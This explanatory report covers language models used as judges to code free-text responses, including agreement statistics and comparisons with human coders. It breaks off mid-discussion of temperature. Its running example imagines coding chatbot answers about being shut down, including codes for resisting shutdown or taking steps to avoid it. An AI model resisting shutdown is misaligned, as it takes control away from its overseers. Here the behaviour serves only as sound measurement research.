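# Language models as coders of free-text responses: how reliable they are, and whether a bare label is enough

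## What does it mean for a language model to code free-text responses?

In social research, coding means assigning free-text responses to categories by stated rules so that researchers can count them. A survey may ask voters to say in their own words what worries them most about the economy. A safety researcher may ask a chatbot what it would do if its operator decided to switch it off. The answers have to be coded before anyone can calculate percentages from them. In the survey, for example, somebody has to decide that "my rent went up again" belongs under housing costs, and then apply the same rule to hundreds of other answers.

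For decades, trained people coded free-text responses, and the field that developed around this work became known as content analysis. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT the same written instructions as their research assistants and had it label tweets and news articles. A few months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used strong large language models (LLMs) to grade the answers of other chatbots. The two uses have since merged, and in this report a judge is any language model that reads a response and assigns codes or scores to it.

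### From a question to a table of counts

In the chatbot example, a researcher asks several models the same question many times: "Your operator has decided to shut you down in ten minutes, and you are halfway through a task. What do you do?" The question and the following sample answer are both invented.

> I would accept the shutdown. That decision belongs to the operator. I would like to finish this report first, though, so that nobody has to start it again.

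To count answers like this one, a researcher first needs a codebook, which contains written definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples for a set of codes. A code, or label, is one category that a coder can assign to a response. The entry for *accepts shutdown* might read, "Use this code when the response agrees to the shutdown. Do not use it when the agreement depends on a condition." Most of the difficulty is in applying the second rule, because wanting to finish the report could be a condition or only a wish. If the codebook doesn't specify which, each coder will decide separately.

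Some researchers take their codes from theory and write the codebook before they read any responses, which *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) calls deductive coding. Others read first and name what they find, as Parikh (2026) did in *Conduct Under Pressure*. The study presented 60 models with uncomfortable situations in which a user pushes for the same thing over four turns, and tested whether the model kept its position. Parikh read 40 of the conversations, wrote down 97 codes and merged them into a smaller set. After one round of revision, the codebook had an overall code, HELD or FOLDED, and 17 codes for how a model held or folded. Parikh then froze the codebook so that every result in the study used the same version.

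Human coding has two stages. First, two or more people separately apply the codebook to a random sample of the responses, and the researcher calculates how often they agree. If they agree well enough, coding moves on to a much larger sample. This produces a table with a row for each response and a column for each code (or one column that holds a single label). The analysis then consists largely of counting the codes, for example to compare the proportion of answers coded as acceptances across models. It no longer uses the text itself, so any distinction that the codes didn't capture will be missing from the results.

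### The same work with a judge

A judge pipeline replaces the human coder with a language model and keeps most of the rest of the coding process. It starts with a prompt containing the codebook and a response. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models repeat classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Each prompt had seven parts: a role for the model to take, a definition of the topic, a description of the original paper and its data, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

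Small details in the prompt can affect the labels. Gilardi and colleagues opened a new chat session for every tweet so that earlier labels could not influence later ones. Parikh hid the names of the models whose conversations the judges were reading. Parikh also removed the author's notes and the agreement figures from the judges' copy of the codebook, because judges in an earlier run had avoided applying codes whose notes mentioned low agreement.

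If the codes are mutually exclusive, a single request can return the one that fits. If several may apply at once, the researcher can ask about all of them together or about each in turn. Chew and colleagues asked about each in turn, which took longer. GPT-3.5 needed about 4 seconds for a document that required one request, and 52 seconds for a tweet with 13 codes to check.

The output has to be something that a program can read, so the prompt prescribes a form, for instance three named fields for code, quote and reason. Parsing is the step in which a program picks out those fields and writes them to the table, and it fails when the model answers in some other shape. Zheng and colleagues kept a column for such failures in a test where judges compared pairs of answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 produced badly formed output in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases, and GPT-4 in none. Those are models of 2023 and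 the rates are small, but a researcher still needs a rule for a response that has no readable code. Running it again is mostly harmless. Dropping it silently is riskier, since the answers that trip up a judge may well be the odd ones that the study is about. (The same program can search for each quote in the original response and flag any that is not there.)

When several judges, or several runs of one judge, code the same response, somebody has to combine their codes before counting them. Parikh used six judges from three companies and counted a manner code as present when at least three of the six marked it. The threshold matters because raising it to four could only have lowered the counts. When the six split three against three on HELD or FOLDED, Parikh left the conversation out of the fold rates.

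The researcher also checks the judge's codes against reference labels, which usually come from human coders. Parikh labelled 198 conversations as HELD or FOLDED, using none that had supplied examples to the codebook, because a judge given some of the answers in advance would look more accurate than it was. For the manner codes, Parikh and two student assistants each coded the same 50 conversations, and Parikh then adjudicated, ruling on the disagreements. Chew and colleagues put the check before the bulk of the coding, so that a code on which the judge does badly can be rewritten or given to human coders. Judges' accuracy varies a good deal with the task and the code, and any errors that remain after the check affect the study's percentages, which statistical methods can partly correct.

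### What a bare label leaves out

The answer about the unfinished report can go into the table in several forms.

| What the judge records | The entry for this response |
|---|---|
| A bare label | *accepts shutdown* |
| A label with a quote and a reason | *accepts shutdown*; "I would accept the shutdown"; the wish to finish the report leaves the decision with the operator |
| Several codes | agrees to the shutdown: yes; defers to the operator: yes; asks for a delay: yes; gives a reason for the delay: yes; describes steps to avoid the shutdown: no |

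Label-only coding records only one category for each response. A different judge could have read the last sentence of the answer as a condition and written *resists shutdown*, and the two labels alone wouldn't show why the judges disagreed. If the judge also records a quote and a reason, a reader can see which sentence the judge relied on and dispute the reading. In tests by Chew and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reported a hashtag in a tweet that had none. It gave the word "Lowest" as the hashtag in its reason, which made the mistake obvious, whereas a bare "yes" would have looked like any other.

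When several codes are recorded, the judge no longer has to decide whether a request for delay amounts to resistance. The researcher can decide that afterwards, in the open, and for all the responses at once. But the judge now makes five decisions instead of one, each of which could be wrong.

So people who complain about bare labels may be complaining about different things. The judge may receive only the words *accepts* and *resists*, without definitions, and have to guess where the line between them is. It may return a code without a quote or a reason as evidence. Or the scheme may lack detail, with one overall category for an answer that did several things. Definitions, evidence and detail can each be missing while the other two are present, as a few studies show.

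| Study | Definitions the judge received | Evidence the judge returned | Detail in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | the research assistants' full codebook | none; the prompt asked for a label | one category per task |
| Chew and colleagues, BBC news articles | little more than the names of five topics | a reason | one topic per article |
| Chew and colleagues, Donald Trump's tweets | short definitions | a reason for each code | 13 yes-or-no codes |
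| Parikh | a full codebook with examples | a word-for-word quote for each code | HELD or FOLDED, plus 17 manner codes |

Gilardi and colleagues gave their model good instructions and had it return only a label. The model that sorted the BBC articles had hardly any instructions but explained every decision. Poor results would therefore not be a reason to write longer definitions in the first case or to ask for explanations in the second. Researchers have tested definitions, evidence and detail separately, and this report presents the results separately below.

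### Measuring how far coders agree

Two coders, human or machine, rarely code a set of responses identically, so studies report how closely they agree. Inter-coder agreement compares different coders on the same responses, while test-retest agreement compares one coder's results from coding the same responses more than once. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Gilardi and colleagues report an "intercoder agreement" for ChatGPT of 91% at the default temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and 97% at a lower one, but these are test-retest figures in the terms used here, because they compare two runs of the same model.

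The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses to which two coders give the same code. Its weakness is that coders often agree by chance, especially when a label is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 responses for *resists shutdown*. Each marks 10 responses, including 5 that both mark.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A does not | 5 | 85 |

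They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 responses, so raw agreement is 90%. But at least one of them saw resistance in 15 responses, and they agree on only 5 of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each coder handed out labels at their usual rate without looking at the responses. Here both would mark a response with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That makes pₑ = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Now let the label be common: each coder marks 50 responses and they share 45. They still disagree on 10 responses and raw agreement is still 90%, but pₑ falls to 0.50 and kappa comes out at 0.80.

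Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the coders' observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs overall. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible. Alpha can be calculated for any number of coders and with some labels missing, which suits a study with six judges and occasional unreadable outputs. In the rare-label example, Dₒ is 0.10. The two coders gave 200 labels between them, 20 of them marks, and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 18% of the time, so alpha is 0.45. Norman and colleagues treat alpha and kappa as equivalent for two coders and unordered categories, which is approximately true. Content analysts commonly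 rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more, and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

The rare-label effect also appears in real data. Nakamura and colleagues independently coded 100 texts from each of their 14 studies themselves. On a label for fiscal policy, pairs of them agreed on 88% of texts on average, and alpha was 0.73. On a label for "Western dysfunction", which applied to fewer than one text in seven, they agreed on 89%, but alpha was 0.39. They also warn that with only 100 texts, changing a single label can move alpha a long way when the label is rare. The same is true of kappa. In the invented example, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52 if coder B had marked just one more of the responses that coder A marked.

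Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, a judge that matches human preferences 85% of the time has a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie. If two labels were used equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

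Chew and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1 to kappa for rare labels, because a handful of disagreements about a rare code can make kappa low even when coders agree on nearly every response. AC1 assumes little chance agreement where a label is rare, and for the 100 responses in the table above it is 0.88, twice the value of kappa. The better coefficient depends on the study's purpose. Kappa is more useful when the rare behaviour is the whole point, as it often is in safety research, because it reflects the coders' disagreement about most of the responses that either of them marked. AC1 is high here because they agreed on the 85 that neither marked. An agreement figure means little to a reader who doesn't know which coefficient it is and how common the label was.

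Multi-code schemes raise a further problem, because each coder now gives a response a set of codes and two sets can overlap in part. Jaccard similarity divides the number of codes that the sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the judge codes the answer about the report as *agrees*, *defers to the operator* and *asks for a delay*, while a human coder has *agrees*, *asks for a delay* and *gives a reason*. They share two of the four codes used between them, so J, the Jaccard similarity, is 0.5. A measure that required identical sets would score this as a failure. Parikh used Jaccard similarity on sets of manner codes to test whether a judge could stand in for one of the human coders. Jaccard similarity has no correction for chance, so a code that everyone applies to nearly every answer raises it. When neither coder assigns any code, the formula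 divides zero by zero, so the study needs a convention for that case.

### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, and not validity, which is whether it captures what the researcher set out to measure. If a codebook counts any response containing the word "accept" as acceptance, two coders who follow it will agree perfectly, however often they repeat the coding, and both will wrongly file "I would never accept being shut down" under *accepts shutdown*. Nakamura and colleagues see a standing tension between reliability and validity, because rules that leave more to the reader's judgement tend to stay closer to the concept than mechanical rules but repeat less well.

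The difference is especially easy to see in language models used as judges, because they can repeat their choices almost perfectly. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would have perfect test-retest reliability. Norman and colleagues showed their judges pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 12, yet both had test-retest reliability of 0.95 or more.

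Gilardi and colleagues found something similar. ChatGPT mostly gave the same labels when it was run again, but when it labeled tweets from January 2023 by whether they concerned content moderation, it matched the trained annotators on only 59% of them. It often mislabeled tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the prompt had no example. Running the same prompt more times would not have exposed the problem, because every run would have had the same gap in its instructions.

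Parikh writes that high agreement on a code shows that the instrument is stable, "not that the construct is the right one." In studies of model behaviour, coding also cannot close the gap between what a model writes and what it does. A code may be a fair reading of a model's answer about being shut down, but that answer may still be a poor guide to what the model does when it faces a shutdown.

No coefficient measures validity directly, so researchers mostly compare the judge's labels with those of careful human readers, assuming that the humans have understood the concept.

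## How closely do judges agree with human coders?

The natural benchmark for a judge is how well two people agree on the same task. If careful readers reach an alpha of only 0.6 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.6 with each of them does about as well as another reader would. Nakamura and colleagues designed their replication of 14 political science studies around this comparison.

Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The other was about whether speakers at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat, and Nakamura and colleagues added it because a concept that is rare in training data should be hard for a model. They took one concept from each study, such as negative campaigning or taxes, and the 13 models and the three authors decided whether each of 100 random texts fitted it. The authors, all doctoral students with training in political science,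 used the same codebook as the models and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked.

Human agreement varied so much between tasks that they reported the results in two groups of seven. The figures are average alphas.

| Tasks | Humans with one another | Models with humans, leaving out Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
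| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Mistral 7B, from May 2024, was the oldest model and did worse than the rest. On the tasks where people agreed more, the best of the other twelve matched them and the weakest fell short by 0.14. On the harder tasks, all twelve agreed with the people slightly better than the people agreed with one another. A judge can do this by being only a little more accurate than each person. Suppose two people each give the intended label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the texts. A judge that is right 85% of the time, and also errs independently, will agree with each of them on 71%.

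A judge can also match human coders and still be unreliable. Only three of the 14 human alphas reached 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On one task, which asked whether parliamentary speeches used emotive rhetoric, the three human coders agreed no more than expected by chance (−0.02), so a judge that only equalled them would be no more usable than they are.

### Models split on the texts that split people

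Even with similar levels of agreement, people and models could struggle with different texts. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they disagreed, then compared each model with the coder they had set aside. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched that coder on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. On the remaining tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

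The models also disagreed with one another more on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that label the text as fitting the concept. It is 0 when all the models give the same label, about 0.26 when two of the 13 differ from the rest, and 0.5 at most. On the tasks with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The increase was almost the same on the other tasks. If the human disagreements had been slips of attention, they would have fallen on texts more or less at random, and we would not expect the models to disagree more on the same texts. So much of the disagreement must come from the texts or from the rules for coding them.

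Expertise did not make the hard texts easier to code. Five specialists with doctorates each coded 20 texts from either the climate task or a fiscal policy task. Half were easy texts, on which the models agreed most, and half were hard texts, on which they agreed least. Agreement among the specialists fell from 93% on the easy texts to 60% on the hard ones, exactly as it did among the three authors.

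Better rules helped on the one task where Nakamura and colleagues tried them, which was deciding whether a foreign policy text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. Human alpha was about 0.27 at first. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for passages that mixed topics. When they coded the same 100 texts again, human alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the more detailed instructions.

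The human gain is probably slightly overstated, since the coders had written the new rules themselves and were seeing the texts for the second time. The models retained nothing from the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the new rules helped. Nakamura and colleagues also randomly assigned crowd workers to the old or the new codebook, and those using the new one disagreed less among themselves (their Gini impurity was 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the old one). Some texts will stay ambiguous under any codebook, and for those the paper proposes reporting bounds on a study's results instead of a single figure.

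### How good were the human coders?

The human coding is the weak point of this comparison, so "as good as humans" here means as good as attentive but untrained people. Coding teams normally train together, code a pilot sample and discuss their disagreements. The three authors did none of this, and they accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also had to reconstruct most of the codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5.

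Nakamura and colleagues tested part of this worry on three further datasets that came with detailed codebooks and the original coders' labels. For nostalgic rhetoric in political sentences, the original coders agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.56, while GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54 and Gemma 3 27B at 0.57. On a 12-category scheme for political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three authors. So the reconstructed codebooks do not seem to explain the main result. The original coders did not agree closely either, so it is still unclear how judges compare with a team that does.

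Crowd workers agreed with the three authors less than the models did. Each of 165 paid online participants in the United States coded 20 texts from one task, half of them easy for the models and half contested. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the crowd workers' alpha with the authors was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models came closer to the authors on 11 tasks. Both figures are low partly because many of the texts were contested. Gilardi and colleagues had already found ChatGPT better than crowd workers in 2023, but they scored both against human labels that they took to be correct, an assumption that Nakamura and colleagues did not make.

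### Messages from economic experiments

In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) set two conditions for a research team to replace its assistants with judges without harming the study. The judges' codes should differ from the assistants' codes no more than two separate human teams' codes differ from each other, and an analysis using the judges' codes should lead to the same conclusions as one using human codes.

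Baranski and colleagues took three published experiments in which participants sent each other free-form messages: a coordination game with leaders, a trust game and a three-player bargaining game. For each experiment, three research assistants from a group of seven coded the messages from scratch. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat coded all three sets, five times each, and the majority decided each code. These are older models, and Baranski and colleagues write that they would probably choose others today.

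Across 16 yes-or-no categories, the average kappa was 0.750 between the judges' majority codes and the assistants' majority codes, and 0.682 between the assistants' codes and those of the original papers. This comparison favours the judges, because the original coders had worked under different instructions and in one case there was only one coder. Comparing individuals who had the same materials is fairer. The average kappa was 0.681 between one judge and one assistant and 0.668 between two assistants, which is nearly the same.

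When Nakamura and colleagues compared their models with the majority vote of the three human coders instead of with each coder separately, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. Studies that use majority or adjudicated reference labels therefore tend to report higher agreement than studies that compare models with individual coders.

Baranski and colleagues then repeated 12 statistical tests from the original papers, using both the judges' codes and the assistants' codes. The two sets of codes gave effects in the same direction in all 12 tests and agreed on statistical significance in 10. Results from the assistants' codes matched those in the original papers slightly less often, on direction in 11 tests and on significance in 9.

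They showed with a small model that the condition about conclusions isn't redundant. Suppose two assistants each give the true code 90% of the time, so that they agree with each other on 82% of messages. A judge that successfully imitates one assistant 82% of the time agrees with that assistant as often as the other assistant does, but it gives the true code on only 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 75.6% of messages. In 2,500 simulated studies, the agreement condition held about half the time. In 36% of those cases, the judge's codes and the assistant's codes still led to different conclusions about whether an effect was significant. Nobody knows how far real judges imitate coders in this way, but the example shows that a judge can agree well with a person and still be less accurate about what the messages mean.

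Agreement was also poor in some categories, which the averages hide. In the bargaining game, two players could split the money and leave the third with nothing. The assistants found talk of such deals in 40% of conversations and the judges in only 21%, with a kappa of 0.46. The judges had missed the players' shorthand, such as "50-50 me you?", which the assistants understood. Kappa rose to 0.76 once the prompt explained the shorthand. Adding examples on which all the assistants agreed did not help, and having the models rewrite their own instructions barely helped.

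Baranski and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from ambiguous messages, as in the political science tasks. When the three judges were unanimous and so were the three assistants, the two sides disagreed in only 2.0% of cases. When either side was split, they disagreed in 35.1%. But a little under half of all the disagreements concerned messages on which the three assistants were unanimous. Such messages are far more common, so the disagreement rate among them is still low, but a message that three people independently read the same way is not obviously ambiguous. In some of these cases, as with the bargaining shorthand, the assistants must have understood something that the judges missed.

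### A higher bar: experienced coders who agree closely

Two studies compared judges with experienced coders who hardly ever disagreed, and came to opposite verdicts.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) used 150 invented interview transcripts in which refugees describe what they still need. Two coders with humanitarian experience assigned each transcript to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or discrimination. They disagreed on 5.3% of the transcripts (alpha = 0.938), and a lead researcher resolved the disagreements. Twenty models in 46 configurations then coded each transcript seven times with the same codebook, and the most frequent code was used as the final one.

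The best of the 46 configurations, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an alpha of 0.922 with the adjudicated labels, and 32 reached at least 0.80. The worst, one of Mistral Large 3, reached 0.169. Agreement often depended on whether the model worked through the transcript before answering, a setting that vendors call reasoning or thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 without it and 0.838 with it. When the best models missed the main need, they usually picked another need that the speaker had presented as important. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the adjudicated code 92.6% of the time, an important secondary need 6.6%, and a need absent from the transcript 0.9%.

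These results are impressive, but 0.922 and 0.938 are not fully comparable. The human figure measures agreement between two people after one reading each, whereas the model's figure measures agreement between its most frequent answer and labels that a third person had already cleaned up. The transcripts may also have been easier than real ones, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from outlines that specified a primary need. The paper is a preprint. KoboToolbox, the organisation behind the study, builds automatic coding into its own software, and the paper declares this interest.

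von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, worked with real answers. Members of a German survey panel had written down why they take part, usually in a few words, and two survey researchers had sorted 5,072 of these answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91. Here the judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral NeMo.

The main measure was macro F1. For a single category, F1 combines precision P (the share of answers the judge put there that belong there) with recall R (the share of answers belonging there that the judge found):

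F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 with every prompt, 0.71 at best, and the two smaller models did worse. GPT-4o reached 0.87 only after fine-tuning, which means further training on answers that people had already coded. That took 4,048 coded answers, about as much human work as older methods need. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o did worse than a conventional classifier that Haensch and others had trained on the same data in 2022, with a median F1 of 0.72 against 0.83.

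Most of the disagreement came from a few categories. The models scored around 0.9 on answers about money, interest and fun, but between 0.02 and 0.3 on three leftover categories, two of which were among the five most common in the data. For instance, the human coders had filed "don't know" and "???" under *no reason*, whereas GPT-4o often treated such answers as having nothing to classify. It did so consistently, with two runs giving almost identical codes.

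Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran their models between November 2024 and January 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would code the same answers. Their study also used real respondents, another language and more than twice as many categories. In addition, macro F1 penalises a judge that fails in a few categories more heavily than alpha does. No study has varied these differences one at a time. The German result is still a reason for caution about leftover categories, because Marston and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness in much newer models. None of the 14 models they examined closely was consistently good at recognising needs that belonged under *other*.

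### When the reference labels come from models

Some published figures are higher than any of these. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a public benchmark on which the best low-cost models reach roughly 97% to 99% agreement with a jury of other models rather than with human coders.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 short social-media-style posts about academic research. The same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then sorted every post into one of five categories, such as genuine praise or sarcastic critique. A post entered the benchmark only if all three models gave it the same label. Haman checked the final labels for obvious mismatches, but no human coder labelled the posts independently.

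Choosing texts in this way matters a great deal, as the specialist check by Nakamura and colleagues shows. On the texts where their models agreed most, models and the three authors gave the same label 96% of the time. On the texts where the models agreed least, the figure was 58%. A benchmark made only of the first kind will produce high scores whatever happens on the second. (The jury itself rejected few posts. In the half of the benchmark with equal numbers in each category, it was unanimous on 500 of 518 candidates. The posts were mostly clear to begin with, because the prompt had asked for ones that a human reader would find easy.)

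Models also resemble one another in how they code responses. In the economic experiments, Baranski and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.82 between different judges, compared with 0.67 between assistants. If all three jurors misread a post in the same way, the benchmark may record their misreading as the correct answer and give credit to a cheaper model that makes the same mistake.

Haman says the results are not definitive evidence that models match trained human coders. They are better evidence that newer models have improved on older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, agreed with the jury on only 79.6% of the posts in the balanced half, so the findings of studies that used it to show the limits of judges may no longer hold.

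### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human coders, based on comparing the judge with individual coders. The test needs at least three human coders who have coded the same sample of responses.

1. Leave one human coder out, say coder A.
2. For each response, work out how well coder A's code matches the codes of the remaining humans, and how well the judge's code matches them. With simple categories, the score can be the share of the remaining humans who gave the same code.
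3. Count the share of responses on which the judge scores at least as well as coder A, and the share on which coder A scores at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than coder A's share minus a margin. The margin allows the judge to be slightly worse, because it is much cheaper and faster.
5. Repeat this with each of the other humans left out, and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate is the proportion of humans against whom the judge succeeds. A judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5.

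In an invented sample of 100 responses, the judge scores better than coder A on 7, coder A scores better on 12, and they tie on 81. The judge therefore does at least as well as coder A on a share of 0.88, and coder A does at least as well as the judge on 0.93. With a margin of 0.10, the judge doesn't win against coder A. It is only 0.05 behind, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so the test can't rule out a true gap of more than 0.10 (p is about 0.13). With a margin of 0.20, the judge wins easily.

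Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see any results. They also need to consider who the human coders are, because careless coders are easy to match. On a task like coding emotive rhetoric, where people agree no better than chance, a judge could pass the test and still produce useless codes. Researchers can use the test to distinguish a judge that is as good as the human coders from one that only looks close in a small sample.

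### Which tasks produce high agreement?

On the political science tasks, agreement between human coders ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance, and the models generally agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with each other. These are seven of the 14 tasks.

| Concept | Human alpha | Raw agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
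| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| The art of ruling | 0.36 | 75% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Agreement tends to be higher on subjects that a text usually names, such as taxes, than on qualities of tone that a reader has to infer, though the enforcement of smoking bans, a very concrete topic, scored only 0.22. Marston and colleagues saw something similar in the refugee transcripts. Nearly all of the 14 models they examined closely had trouble with physical safety, but only three had trouble with medical treatment. They suggest that people say outright that they need medicine but often only hint that they are afraid. Six of the 14 were also weak at recognising discrimination, and tended to record a medical need when a speaker had been refused medical care because of who they were. Sarcasm causes similar difficulty.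 Across the 59 models that Haman tested, average recall in the balanced half was 52% for sarcastic critique and above 90% for each of the other four categories.

Leftover categories were a problem in all three studies that had them. Two were the studies of survey answers and humanitarian needs. The third was one of the economic experiments, which had a category for social banter that the judges applied to 45% of messages and the assistants to 19%. A leftover category has no content of its own, so a coder has to rule out everything else first. People also found the banter category hard, with a kappa of only 0.48 between the assistants and the original coders.

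Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six features of a text could predict how difficult it is to code: length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns and errors. Only length had a statistically significant link, and only with human disagreement. They suspect that difficulty depends on where a text falls in relation to a specific coding rule. In the parliamentary speeches, for example, members constantly thank and praise one another, and the codebook did not specify whether routine courtesy counts as emotive.

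If that is right, researchers can't use published averages to predict how well a judge will do on a new codebook, and somebody has to code a sample by hand. Even a small sample can expose a serious problem. Baranski and colleagues repeatedly drew a random tenth of the bargaining conversations and recalculated kappa for the category that the judges had misread. Kappa was below 0.6, the usual threshold for substantial agreement, in 97% of the draws.

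## Why does a judge give inconsistent labels?

A judge can assign different codes to the same response even when the researcher sends the same prompt twice. A judge that gives nearly identical codes on repeated runs can still change them when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options or the version of the model. Ambiguous texts and vague definitions make both problems more likely, but they don't explain why a judge gives one label at one time and a different label at another.

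A majority vote over repeated runs helps only with random causes, so systematic causes need a different remedy. In most of the research, judges picked the better of two answers or gave scores, so the figures don't translate directly into error rates for coding.

### The same prompt, run again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on identical prompts. In one task, the judge read an article and a summary of it, and labelled the summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article. This is close to coding with two codes. In another, which used MT-Bench, the judge read two chatbots' conversations with a user and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives each judge's test-retest alpha.

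| Judge | Consistent or inconsistent summary | Better of two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen 3 32B, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs on only 61.3% of items. Human raters also disagreed with one another on these items (alpha = 0.478). The benchmark has no repeat ratings by the same person, so it is unknown how often one person would give the same verdict again.

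Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the judges score summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were erratic on fluency. A judge's reliability may therefore depend on the question, even when the text is the same.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two answers to the same question 50 times, for 29 questions. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, so a split of 43 to 7 gives a flip rate of 14%. The mean was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge had eight questions with flip rates above 20%, which pulled up the means. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten.

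A flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If a judge's verdicts split 80% to 20%, two independent runs give different verdicts 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. However, Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, which made the choice hard, and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips may be due to the order.

These flip rates probably overstate how unstable codes are, because most coding doesn't require a judge to choose between two good answers. A judge asked whether a response agrees to a shutdown will often find a plain yes or no. The summary task is a better guide, though it also requires the judge to check facts against a second text. In the coding tests by Gilardi and colleagues, ChatGPT repeated 91% of its labels at the default temperature. The uneven pattern probably carries over to coding, since some responses fit a code much more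 clearly than others. If so, high average test-retest agreement can hide a group of responses whose codes are nearly random.

### What temperature does, and what it leaves

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

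Suppose a judge chooses between two codes, and *accepts* scores 0.5 higher than *resists*. At a temperature of 1, it writes *accepts* 62% of the time, and two runs disagree 47% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes *accepts* 73% of the time, and at 0.1, over 99%. At zero, the program takes the token with the highest score.

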